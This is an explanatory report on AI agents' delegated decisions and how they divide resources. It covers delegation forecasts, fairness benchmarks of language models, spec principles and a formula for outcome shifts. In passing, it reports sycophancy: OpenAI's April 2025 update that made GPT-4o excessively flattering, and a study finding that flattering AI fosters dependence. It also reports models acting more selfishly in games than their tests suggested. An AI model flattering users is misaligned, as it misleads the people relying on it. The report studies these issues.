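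A forecaster shouldn't assume that institutional delegation will drop in December 2027, because token reviews would leave the decisions with the agent. The duties will also do little to reduce incidental delegation, because a calendar agent that finds meeting times would not normally count as high-risk, even if it gives the same person the worst slot every week.

### What evolutionary models predict

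Pressure from competitors is hard to study in a one-off experiment. If a rival saves money by letting an agent allocate shifts, a company may have to follow even if its managers would rather not. Evolutionary models represent this kind of pressure by assuming that successful behaviour spreads, because people copy it or because those who behave differently go out of business. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies this approach to the choice between relying on AI and checking its work. A standard version, the replicator equation, has a strategy grow whenever it earns more than the population average. If a share p of people delegate, then:

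rate of change of p = p × (1 − p) × (payoff from delegating − payoff from deciding oneself)

Delegation grows slowly when few people delegate, fastest when half do, and slowly again when nearly everyone does. If the payoff advantage of delegating stays constant, the odds of delegating grow by the same factor every year. In most situations this advantage will change, because the payoff from using an agent depends on what everyone else is doing.

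Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, show how much difference this can make. In their model, everyone plays a prisoner's dilemma through an AI agent and chooses between two types. A "moral" agent always cooperates, while an unconstrained one can cooperate or defect. Players see which type the other has chosen before they act. Some players are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who like mutual cooperation but will cooperate only if they think the other player probably will too.

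In Ao and Wu's numerical example, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays 1. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector 5. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation. Without AI, they cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. The moral agent lets them cooperate when there are fewer of them, because it works as a visible promise. If x is the share of conditional cooperators, and x is between one-sixth and one-half, the share of them who choose the moral agent is:

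1 − (1 − x) ÷ 5x

When 40 percent of the population are conditional cooperators, 70 percent of them use the moral agent, or 28 percent of everyone. But selfish players can also see the promise and exploit it, earning 2.12 on average compared with 1.31 for conditional cooperators. Only material earnings, not satisfaction, determine who does well, so selfishness spreads. When conditional cooperators have fallen to 20 percent, only 4 percent of the population use the moral agent, and nobody uses it once they fall to one-sixth.

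The outcome can change if players are allowed to refuse to deal with someone after seeing that person's agent. Both types might then choose the moral agent and turn away anyone who doesn't, so everyone earns 3 and selfish people have no advantage. Ao and Wu show that this outcome is possible, but there are others in which selfish people still do better, and the model doesn't determine which will occur.

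The model doesn't predict a delegation rate, because everyone in it already uses an agent and chooses only which type. It also assumes that people's preferences change according to what earns the most, which could take far longer than the few years a forecast covers. Forecasters can still use it to identify what to watch. An agent with strict fairness rules may lose users if others can exploit it, but may keep them if its users can avoid the exploiters.

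Other models are more favourable to delegation. Han and colleagues describe one based on the collective risk dilemma, in which people can play for themselves or delegate. In this model, choosing a ready-made agent is the most beneficial option in the long run, but people may not choose it. The original experiment, first described in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), didn't let participants choose whether to delegate, and most of them preferred to play for themselves. Han and colleagues say that such models still need experiments to test their predictions and assumptions.

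### Three scenarios for the end of 2028

The scenarios below start from the 0.9 percent of Claude conversations in which users handed over value-laden actions in December 2025. No comparable figure exists for institutional or incidental delegation, so for those the table sets the number of decisions in 2026 at 100.

| Kind of delegation | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit (share of conversations) | 0.9% | 2% | 7% |
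| Institutional (2026 = 100) | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Incidental (2026 = 100) | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |

The low scenario assumes that distrust and disappointment cancel out the effects of lower costs, so the odds of explicit delegation don't change. Institutions add agents in some places but give real control back to people in others, partly because of the EU's rules. People give agents twice as many tasks, but the share of open conflicts that agents settle without asking falls from an assumed half to a quarter.

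In the middle scenario, the odds of explicit delegation grow by 30 percent a year as agents become more convenient, while trust stays flat. Institutions double the number of decisions they leave to agents, mainly to save money. Agents get four times as many tasks and ask about conflicts as often as they do now.

In the high scenario, the odds of explicit delegation double every year. Competition pushes institutions to make agents the default, and reviewers approve nearly everything. People give agents ten times as many tasks, and the agents settle 80 percent of open conflicts without asking.

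These growth rates are assumptions, stated so that the forecast can be tested. Sharma and colleagues published their rating prompts, so researchers with access to the data could repeat the count in December 2027 using the same rating model. A result near 0.9 percent would support the low scenario for explicit delegation, 1.5 percent the middle one and 3.5 percent the high one. The researchers would need to use ordinary conversations again, because those that users choose to rate could show a rise even if behaviour hadn't changed.

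The most informative sign for institutional delegation is how often reviewers change an agent's decisions once the EU's duties apply. The low scenario is more likely if they regularly overturn bad allocations and the number of decisions left to agents holds steady. A gradual spread to new departments would fit the middle scenario. The high scenario is more likely if organisations make agents the default and their reviewers, when tested, miss most of the deliberately bad splits.

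For incidental delegation, organisations could sample their agents' tasks and count how often an agent settled a conflict without asking the user. The low-growth scenario best fits if agents refer more conflicts back to users. The middle scenario best fits if the workload grows but the share of conflicts settled without asking stays about the same, and the high-growth scenario if agents ask less often even as their workload grows.

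Explicit, incidental and institutional delegation can follow different scenarios. Americans' use of AI grew by 9 percentage points in a year in which their trust in its ethical decisions didn't measurably change, and Claude's users mostly give it loosely specified goals. The most likely combination is therefore low or middle growth in explicit delegation and middle or high growth in incidental delegation. Institutional delegation is the hardest to forecast, because a few purchases by large employers or public agencies could change the total.

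## How AI agents divide resources when instructions leave room

As AI agents take on more tasks, they will settle more conflicts that their instructions don't cover. Who gains will then depend on how the agent divides resources by default. Developers publish some of the principles that shape these defaults, and researchers have begun to measure how AI models behave, though mostly in games and simulations.

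### The layers behind a split

Suppose the manager's agent is part of her company's payroll software. The developer of the underlying AI model wrote principles for it and trained it. The payroll company added standing instructions, such as "reward measurable performance". The manager then types "split the $900 fairly", and the agent reads the project records. Each of these layers can change what Anna, Ben and Carl get.

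Developers' written principles mainly settle whose wishes come first. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reorganised its published principles, called the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, companies that build on its models direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the work within both.

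None of the five values is fairness between people. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, which mostly benefits whoever gives the instructions. The interests of the people affected fall mainly under harm minimisation and under care, which includes attending to their circumstances and following social and professional norms. An agent that followed these principles would work for the manager and consider Carl's situation, but would not argue his case.

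In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI doesn't want models to follow instructions only literally, but it also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should raise consequences the user may have overlooked and ask for clarification when necessary. So the agent should tell the manager that paying by the hour gives Carl only $100, and ask whether she wants that. It shouldn't quietly raise his bonus because it predicts that she will regret a small one.

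Users can explicitly override OpenAI's user-level principles, and its guidelines are weaker defaults that can give way to context. The October version moved a principle about controlling and communicating side effects down to user level. A scheduling agent that takes up Ben's evenings to find a meeting time is arguably causing a side effect, so the change could matter for incidental delegation. Mowshowitz regrets the change but also reports that Claude Opus, an AI model, judged it to make no practical difference.

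Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. It is easier to check whether a model has obeyed a rule about whose instructions take priority, but a description of good character may be more useful in cases the rules don't cover. Neither approach alone determines how many hours of work an idea is worth. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, and dividing a bonus among three people with good claims is a difficult case.

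Training can also produce behaviour that the written principles discourage. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec "a north star" towards which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the October version of the spec.

*SpecEval* (2025) recounts how an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged flattery. OpenAI traced the problem partly to an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training on ratings could also distort allocations, favouring principals over the people affected by their decisions, because the manager can rate the agent's split but Carl can't.

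### One budget, three rules

Even a well-trained agent needs a rule for weighing people's interests, and reasonable rules can produce opposite results. Suppose the manager has $900 for training courses instead of bonuses. Each $100 of training raises the recipient's monthly commission by $60 for Anna, $40 for Ben and $20 for Carl. Before the training, Anna earns $3,000 a month, Ben $2,600 and Carl $2,400.

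A utilitarian rule maximizes total benefit, an equal split gives everyone the same amount, and a worst-off-first rule maximizes the benefit to whoever has least.

| Rule | Anna | Ben | Carl | Rise in total monthly earnings | Carl's monthly earnings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | $900 | $0 | $0 | $540 | $2,400 |
| Equal split | $300 | $300 | $300 | $360 | $2,460 |
| Worst-off first | $0 | $0 | $900 | $180 | $2,580 |

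Carl gets nothing, a third of the money or all of it, depending on the rule. The team's total gain is three times as large under the utilitarian rule as under the worst-off-first rule. Utilitarians care about well-being rather than dollars, and an extra dollar may do less for someone who already earns more. The utilitarian rule still gives Anna the whole budget if the value of a dollar falls in proportion to a person's earnings, because each course helps her so much more.

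All three divisions are defensible answers to "use this money well", but a slightly different request would point the agent towards one of them. "Get the most out of this budget" suggests sending Anna on every course, and "help the people who need it" suggests sending Carl. The choice of rule matters less when people are alike. If all three people earned the same, gained equally from the courses and benefited less from each additional course, every rule would give them $300 each.

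### Output against equality

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how 20 models from 2025 trade output against equality. Each model played the mayor of a small town and assigned tasks to 12 members, played by smaller language models of varying ability. Members' only income was a commission for each task they received, whether or not they solved it. Each of the 63 scenarios had 50 tasks, and the mayor could reassign a task if a member failed. The instructions were to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", but they didn't specify how to weigh fairness against efficiency.

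The researchers measured efficiency as return on investment:

return on investment = number of tasks solved ÷ total cost

The cost of a task depended on the length of the member's answer, adjusted for how quickly that kind of model produces text. For equality, they used the Gini coefficient, which compares every person's amount with every other person's:

Gini = sum of the differences between all pairs ÷ (2 × number of people² × average amount)

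If Anna, Ben and Carl get $200, $600 and $100, the differences between them are $400, $100 and $500. The sum counts each pair twice, so it comes to $2,000. Dividing that by 2 × 9 × $300 gives a Gini of 0.37. An equal split has a Gini of 0, and the figure approaches 1 when one person in a large group gets everything.

A model's overall score was its return on investment multiplied by 1 minus its Gini. The researchers also scored some simple rules for comparison.

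| Who or what assigned the tasks | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return on investment | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: members with the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (highest-scoring model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Grok 4 | 0.62 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning (lowest-scoring model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

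All 20 models divided the work less equally than random choice did. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of them have a strong utilitarian default, but the returns make that doubtful. No model achieved a return above 70, while the rule that favoured the best performers reached 122, so if the models were trying to maximise output, they did it poorly. Fifteen of the 20 scored lower overall than random choice, and two simple rules outscored every model.

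Grok 4 achieved about the same return as random choice, but with far more inequality. The prompt included a profile of each member's general ability, and the number of tasks Grok 4 gave each member correlated strongly with those profiles (0.88) but only weakly with the returns members produced (0.26). Several other models also relied heavily on the profiles. An agent that made the same mistake with the $900 might pay the person with the most impressive job title. Anyone who saw only the resulting split could wrongly conclude that the agent believes talented people deserve more.

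The overall score also contains a value judgement. It multiplies the two measures, so doubling output counts as much as doubling equality, and a rule that concentrated the work on a few members could still outscore every model. The Gini coefficient also ignores who receives the money. In the training example, giving all $900 to either Anna or Carl produces a Gini of 0.67, although one choice helps the highest earner and the other the lowest. The town's members all started with no tasks, so the benchmark can't show how a model responds to need.

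### How instructions and answer length changed the result

Shi and colleagues added different passages to the instructions of ten models. Promising rewards for an equal distribution, or threatening penalties for an unequal one, raised equality by 0.08 on average. Return on investment fell by 7.3 points with the promise and 6.3 with the threat. Appeals to social norms raised equality by 0.03, and appeals to fairness as a value in itself raised it by 0.02.

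Claude Sonnet 4 reacted most strongly. Threatening to penalise inequality raised its equality score by 0.23, which is about the gap between the most and least equal of the 20 models. One passage in a payroll company's instructions could therefore matter as much as the choice of model. This sensitivity is not necessarily a weakness, because the model can also infer from the threat what its operator wants, and an agent that ignored it would be harder to control.

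The effect of answer length is more worrying, because people who limit it do not intend to change who gets the work. When Shi and colleagues made nine models explain each assignment in a single sentence, inequality rose in eight of them. They describe this as a shift towards utilitarianism, but their detailed results, in which the column headings appear to be in the wrong order, show that return on investment rose in only five models and fell in the other four. A company that shortened its agent's reasoning to save money could end up with more unequal bonuses and no gain in output.

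### Which shares models accept

An agent can also act for someone who receives a share. Ben might have one decide whether to accept or dispute his bonus. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in this position. They measured whether a model finds its own share acceptable, so their results don't show how it would divide things among others.

In a typical question, four pirates have found ten items that are worth $236 in total to the participant, who receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73. The participant then says whether this share is acceptable. Two standards from the theory of fair division give different tests:

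- A share is proportional if it is worth at least an equal fraction of the total to the person who gets it. A quarter of $236 is $59, so the trophy and jacket pass.
- A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. The trophy and jacket fail if another pirate's items are worth $80 to the participant.

Items such as trophies can't be cut up, so sometimes no allocation meets either standard for everyone. Researchers therefore also use weaker standards, such as one that allows envy if removing a single item from the other person's share would end it.

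An earlier study asked 150 people ten such questions each. Han, Hosseini and colleagues gave the models the same questions in the same order. A model's answer matched the corresponding person's between 55 and 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing on a yes-or-no question. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the study, matched 61 percent of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4-14B.

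Most models were stricter than people, and the models with the most advanced reasoning almost never accepted divisions that met only a standard weaker than proportionality. The table shows how often participants considered a division acceptable. In the first two rows, all the shares were proportional or met a weaker standard. In the last row, someone who chose to keep their own share counted as accepting it.

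| What the participant saw or was asked | People | GPT-5.6-Terra | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own share | 80% | 33% | 33% |
| Everyone's shares | 86% | 19% | 14% |
| "Do you find your share acceptable?" | 73% | 30% | 25% |
| Keep your share or swap it? | 31% | 26% | 46% |

The wording of the question affected people's answers more than GPT-5.6-Terra's, and it shifted DeepSeek-R1's in the opposite direction. People are therefore sensitive to framing too, but a model may respond to it differently from the person it represents. Changing the story had much less effect, with few consistent differences in the models' answers when the pirates became siblings or refugees, or when the treasure became disaster relief.

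The researchers also used another language model to identify the standard that three of the models applied in their written reasoning. When a model saw only its own share, it usually checked whether the share was proportional. When it had to decide whether to swap, it mostly considered its own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. The decision a model faced influenced its idea of fairness more than the formal properties of the division did.

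A substantial minority of people also made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, while most models never did. Every model took more than 80 percent of the available swaps that would benefit both sides, whereas people took fewer than half.

Based on these results, Ben's agent might reject a bonus that Ben would have accepted. That could win him more money or start an unwanted dispute with the manager. The comparison is limited because the human participants came mainly from the US and Canada and nobody in the questions had earned or needed anything. Han, Hosseini and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models dividing items among other people gave more weight to total value than humans did. That is consistent with the conclusion of Shi and colleagues, whose study had the added problem that models failed to recognise who performs well.

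### Separating preferences from mistakes

An agent that gives someone too little may undervalue that person's interests or misjudge what would help them. The distinction matters because new instructions might change the agent's priorities but won't necessarily make its judgments more accurate. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) developed a method for distinguishing these two causes and applied it to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, three fairly small models that they could run on their own equipment.

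1. They gave a model a description of what to value, such as its partner's earnings or the environment. In a control condition they gave it no description.
2. The model played three games with a partner that followed a fixed, openly stated strategy. In a public goods game, contributions cost the contributor but raise total earnings. In a version of the collective risk dilemma, contributions prevent a possible loss. In a common-pool game, players can exhaust a shared resource. Each game had 500 scenarios, which varied the number of rounds and who started out richer, among other things.
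3. The researchers assumed that a player cares to some extent about its own final earnings (X), its partner's (Y), the gap between them and the effect on the environment (E). Leaving aside a constant that only sets the scale, an outcome is worth:

   value = m × [(1 − a) × X + a × Y] − q × |X − Y| + v × E

The researchers described a player's preferences by the weight on earnings (m), the share of that weight that goes to the partner (a), the dislike of inequality (q) and the concern for the environment (v). A negative q means the player likes inequality, and m + |q| + v = 1. They also allowed for mistakes. A player might consider only the current round, care too little about later rounds, repeat its last choice out of habit, sometimes choose at random, or favour better options only slightly over worse ones. The researchers calculated how likely the model's actual choices would be under many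 combinations of weights and mistakes, and estimated the combinations that best explained those choices. They then tested these estimates on scenarios they had set aside and on the other two games.

Step 5 needs many scenarios because a model's choices in one scenario can have more than one explanation. Suppose a model can take 10 tokens and leave its partner 2, or take 8 tokens for each of them, and it picks each option half the time. It might put a quarter of its weight on the partner's earnings and the rest on its own, which makes both options worth 8, or it might be choosing at random. If the second option gave the partner 16 tokens, the model that weighs its partner's earnings would value that option at 10 and should usually take it, while a random chooser would still take it half the time.

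Estimating both the models' preferences and their mistakes predicted their choices better than estimating the mistakes alone or assuming that the models perfectly pursued the values in their descriptions. So the models made errors, and their priorities also differed from the ones the researchers had assigned them.

### Generous in tests, selfish in games

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 one-shot tests, mostly adapted from ones that economists and psychologists use with people. In these tests, all three models without a description valued their partner's earnings about as much as their own, but in the games they gave their partner's earnings almost no weight. They also earned more for themselves in the final round than the tests predicted. Poor planning can't explain that, because no later rounds remained to plan for. In both the tests and the games, the models put almost no weight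 on the gap between the players' earnings.

By contrast, estimates from one game usually helped predict another. A developer who tests a model with a few hypothetical dictator games may therefore get a much too favourable impression of how it will bargain.

Telling models what to value worked well at the extremes. Models told to care only about their partner put about 93 percent of their earnings weight on the partner in the games, compared with 5 percent for models told to care only about themselves. Intermediate instructions were less effective. Descriptions meant to give earnings a third or half of the total weight produced nearly the same average weight in the games (0.47 and 0.48). The effect of an instruction could also vary by game. Models told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.99 in the collective risk dilemma but only 0.42 in the common-pool game.

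For the manager, this suggests that the instruction "give everyone the same" is safer than "reward contribution, but also consider need". The evidence is indirect, because the models in the games were earning tokens for themselves, while her agent has no share of the $900. The method also can't detect motives that the formula leaves out, such as rewarding effort, and more than one combination of preferences and mistakes may fit the same choices.

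### From tests to deployed agents

All 20 models in the town simulation date from 2025, and developers have since released newer ones. The newer models are more capable, but they don't necessarily divide work better. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for first on a popular ranking of chat ability at the time, but came 13th and 19th in the simulation. The more recent GPT-5.6-Terra still gave answers far from people's. Neither result shows how a current model would divide a bonus pool.

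The simulation may also have seemed less human than its designers intended. The mayor's prompt described the town's members by their scores on AI benchmarks, including one described as testing "the model's ability to follow explicit formatting instructions". A capable model could infer that the members were software. It would then have little reason to make sure they all got enough work, and might treat Anna, Ben and Carl differently.

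None of the three studies let a model ask what its user wanted. The mayor had to assign every task, the pirates had to answer, and the players had to pick a number. OpenAI's principles call for clarification when a request is unclear, so a deployed agent that follows them might ask a person to settle many of these conflicts. The tests are more relevant to agents that seldom ask.

Sensitivity to framing limits what we can predict from each study. Abels and colleagues used a single wording for each game and each description, so it is unclear how much another wording would have changed their estimates. In the other two studies, changing the instructions or the question changed some results substantially. The exact figures are therefore unlikely to apply to a payroll agent. But its allocations will probably also depend on details its users don't think of as decisions about fairness, such as the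 length of its answers or the information it receives first.

A payroll company could learn more by testing its own agent on its own decisions. It could take ten past bonus pools, have the agent divide each one under four instructions, such as "split this fairly" and "reward contribution", and run each combination five times, for 200 runs in total. If Anna's bonus varies by $10 between repeats but by $150 between instructions, her bonus depends heavily on the wording, and the company should ask managers to choose a rule rather than type a request. It could also change the order of the names, remove job titles or shorten the agent's reasoning, none of which should affect anyone's pay. The company would have to repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model, because the agent's default way of dividing a pool can change even if the payroll software and the manager's request stay the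 same.

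## How to calculate how much depends on an agent's values

An agent's default allocation matters only when people delegate a decision and their instructions leave the trade-off open. Even then, it changes nothing if the principal would have chosen the same split. These conditions suggest a simple formula:

average shift in outcomes = d × u × g

- d is the delegation rate, the share of all decisions that people hand to the agent.
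- u is the share of those delegated decisions in which the instructions leave the trade-off open.
- g is the gap between the agent's default and what the principal would have chosen.

The formula is only an illustration, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

### A thousand $10 divisions

Suppose a thousand people each have $10 to divide with a stranger. In Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games, people gave away about 28 percent on average. An agent that splits the money equally gives 50 percent, so g is 22 percentage points. For d, take the 27.8 percent of people who left the charity choice to an AI in Hüholt and Szech's second study, and assume that half of those who delegate give open instructions:

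0.278 × 0.5 × 22 = 3.1 percentage points

Recipients would get about $306 more out of the $10,000. If 60 percent of people delegated, the shift would be 6.6 points, or $660.

These inputs come from different tasks. Dictators can gain money from their choice, but people choosing between the charities could not. The value of u and the equal split are both guesses. The models in the town simulation, for instance, divided work much less equally than random choice did.

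The average gift of 28 percent also depends on the situation. *Incentivization matters* (Grech, Nax and Soos, 2022) corrected 286 standard errors and 10 averages in Engel's data and found that most of the original results held. In the corrected analysis, people gave about 13 percentage points more when recipients seemed deserving and 17 points less when the givers had earned the money. An equal split would therefore exceed the average gift by very roughly 9 points in the first case and 39 in the second.

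Because the formula multiplies its inputs, uncertainty about them compounds. If d is between 0.17 and 0.30, as in Hüholt and Szech's studies, u is between 0.2 and 0.8, and g is between 9 and 39 points, the shift could range from 0.3 to 9.4 points.

An average can also hide large changes for individuals. If one principal would give $2 and another $8, an agent that gives $5 both times leaves the average gift unchanged but changes each recipient's amount by $3. To measure how much individual results depend on the agent, a researcher should average the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their direction. For the $900 bonus, that means calculating the gap separately for Anna, Ben and Carl.

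### Why a shared default doesn't average out

A shift of 3 points is small compared with the differences between people. Suppose the standard deviation of individual gifts is 20 points. When a thousand people decide independently, the generous and the stingy largely offset each other, so the standard error of their average is only

20 ÷ √1,000 = 0.6 points

With a million people, it would be 0.02 points. But if everyone who delegates uses the same model, the shift is 3.1 points whether there are a thousand people or a million.

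Even a weak tendency to err in the same direction matters. If the average correlation between any two people's choices is ρ, then the average of n choices varies as much as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

equivalent number of independent deciders = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With a thousand people and a correlation of just 0.05, the equivalent number of independent people is about 20, and the standard error rises from 0.6 to 4.5 points.

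Correlation also affects how bad luck is distributed. Suppose one manager in five undervalues people like Anna, and she works for three managers in turn. If they decide independently, the chance that all three undervalue her is 0.8 percent. If all three use the same agent, which has a one-in-five chance of undervaluing people like her, the chance is 20 percent. The expected number of unfair bonuses is the same, but with the shared agent they are much more likely to go to the same person every time. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes evidence of this from Bommasani and colleagues, who found that separately deployed models gave the same individuals the same decisions. It also describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that when many firms adopt one algorithm, they can end up worse off overall, even if it is better than any alternative each firm has.

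*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that using one algorithm for every decision raises the risk of systematically excluding some people, and notes that a single algorithm could make decisions more consistent. Human managers' decisions are not fully independent of each other either. If most managers already value hours above ideas, Anna has the same problem without any AI. It may also be easier to change one agent's default than a thousand managers' habits.

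How similar people's decisions become when they use AI seems to depend on what they leave unstated. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data-science platform, between 2019 and mid-2026. Many of these programs need a random seed, an arbitrary number that makes their results repeatable. The share of seeded programs that used the number 42, a programmers' joke from a Douglas Adams novel, rose from roughly two in five when ChatGPT came out to 91.9 percent in May 2026. Variable names and methods of loading data also became more alike, but the choice of machine-learning method did not. Burtch attributes this difference to people telling the AI which method to use but letting it choose the seed.

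The same could happen with allocations. Managers who tell their agents how much an idea is worth would still get different splits, while those who type "split this fairly" would get similar ones. But Kaggle rewards contestants for finding a better approach than their rivals, and managers have no such reason to be original. The programs' approaches were also slightly more alike in contests where more of the code comments looked AI-written.

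Instructions can even make results more varied. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated in person. Without such differences in instructions, models may stay alike even when they are rewarded for differing. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites a 2026 experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which people became less alike in coordination games that rewarded different choices, but language models did not.

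### When the three numbers affect one another

Multiplying three averages gives the right answer only if the quantities being averaged are unrelated, and they probably aren't. For example, people delegate difficult decisions more often. Suppose half of all decisions are very easy and half very difficult, and people delegate 16.8 percent of the easy ones and 41.0 percent of the difficult ones, as in Hüholt and Szech's second study. With u at 0.5 and an average gap of 22 points, the formula gives a shift of 3.2 points. If the gap is 12 points for easy decisions and 32 for difficult ones, the shift is 3.8 points. If those gaps are reversed, the shift is 2.6 points.

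It is hard to say which is more likely, because g is hard to define for a difficult decision. Someone torn between giving $2 and $5 might give either amount, depending on the day. She would probably also give vaguer instructions, which would increase u.

People may also abandon an agent whose values they dislike, so that d falls as g rises. Suppose 60 percent of people would use an agent that always chose as they would, and this share falls steadily until nobody uses an agent with a gap of 60 points. With u still at 0.5, the results are:

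| Gap between the agent and its users | Delegation rate | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 50% | 2.5 points |
| 30 points | 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50 points | 10% | 2.5 points |

Under these assumptions, an agent changes outcomes most when its values differ noticeably from those of its users, but not enough to drive most of them away. An agent with extreme values has little effect because few people use it.

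The shift also depends on who delegates. In Engel's meta-analysis, 36 percent of dictators gave nothing, so the rest must have given about 44 percent on average. If only people who would have given something use the equal-splitting agent, the gap between the agent's split and what its users would have given shrinks from 22 points to 6. The shift in the first example then falls from 3.1 points to 0.8, even if the delegation rate stays the same.

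People can leave an agent because of its values only if they notice how it decides. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 US adults chose which of two AI agents would pick lotteries for them. One agent had data on their past choices, and the other had instructions they had written. Participants mostly chose the agent they expected to match their preferences better, but they picked the better match no more often than chance. Carl has even less influence, because he can't switch agents if he dislikes the one his manager uses.

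### Agents that take the user's side

People who choose between agents may favour one that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a flattering model more than one that didn't flatter them, considered it more capable and more moral, and were more willing to use it again.

Suppose half of the people who give open instructions use an agent that gives 50 percent to the recipient, and half use one that gives 10 percent. The average gift is 30 percent, 2 points above what people would give themselves. If neither agent changes but users move to the second, which favours them, until it has 80 percent of the market, the average falls to 18 percent, 10 points below what they would give themselves. With d at 0.278 and u at 0.5, recipients go from gaining 0.3 points to losing 1.4.

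The formula measures how far an agent moves outcomes away from what principals would have chosen, and a small shift is not always good. If a founder wants $6,000 of a $9,000 bonus pool and picks an agent that gives her that amount, g is zero, even though her employees may consider the division unfair. To measure unfairness, a researcher would have to replace the principal's choice in the formula with a standard that the affected people or impartial observers accept.

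People's views as observers are a poor guide to which agents they will use. Hüholt and Szech cite research by Bonnefon and colleagues in which people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, but preferred not to ride in one. Survey respondents might likewise approve of a bonus agent that puts the lowest earners first, even if few founders wanted to use it.

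### Adding human review

If reviewers undo a share r of the shift, the remaining shift is d × u × g × (1 − r). The evidence on review suggests that r could be close to zero where approval is a formality. It would be negative if the reviewer were biased in the same direction as the agent.

A principal who reviews an agent's decisions can also create a bias that the agent didn't have. Hüholt and Szech mention an experiment by Krügel and colleagues in which people did not correct a machine's decision when it benefited them. Suppose an agent misjudges every $10 split by $1, half the time in the principal's favour and half the time against her, so the errors cancel out on average. If she corrects half of the errors that cost her money and none of those that favour her, she gains an average of 25 cents per split at the recipient's expense.

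### Asking the principal

An agent can ask its principal what she wants, infer it from her past choices, or rely on a default that its developer chose for everyone. Asking is the most direct, but people find it hard to put their preferences into words. Ellis and Huang's participants made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.5. They had at least a minute to write and could earn more if the agent chose well. The agent matched 71 percent of their later choices when given only the instructions, and 74 percent when given only the 13 earlier choices. It needed just two of those earlier choices to do as well as it did with the instructions.

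The problem was mainly how the instructions were written, since instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the past choices. About half of the participants were better off with the agent that had their choices, a quarter were better off with the agent that had their instructions, and the rest did equally well with either. These choices were about risk and involved no one else's money. People may find it even harder to say how much an idea is worth compared with an evening of overtime.

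Letting people revise a description of themselves makes them more confident in an agent, but it may not make the agent accurate. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that would represent them in decisions about household energy, such as when to charge an electric car. Most came to think that their agent represented them well, but when the participants and their agents answered the same questions, the match was mixed. The agents were more decisive than the people and much more like one another. Fell warns that co-design can become an "overtrust engine". The similarity between agents could also mean that a thousand personal agents behave more like a single shared one than their users realise.

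*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) tested a personal agent on a much more serious decision. In advance care planning, people record which medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. Fifteen people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, trained an agent to speak for them, telling it what they valued and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. In each of five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, they decided whether they would want resuscitation, then saw the agent's recommendation and reasons and said whether they agreed.

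Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 87 percent. But in nine of those cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, so it had matched their own decisions in only 56 of the 75 cases, or 75 percent. Disagreement fell from 25 percent to 13 percent after participants read the agent's reasons, so a researcher who measures g by asking people whether they approve of an agent's choice could greatly underestimate it.

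Some participants may have changed their minds because the agent helped them understand what they wanted. One said it gave her words for what she was feeling. Others may have deferred to a fluent explanation, and one man complained that the agent was too agreeable. Nine cases are too few to tell these possibilities apart.

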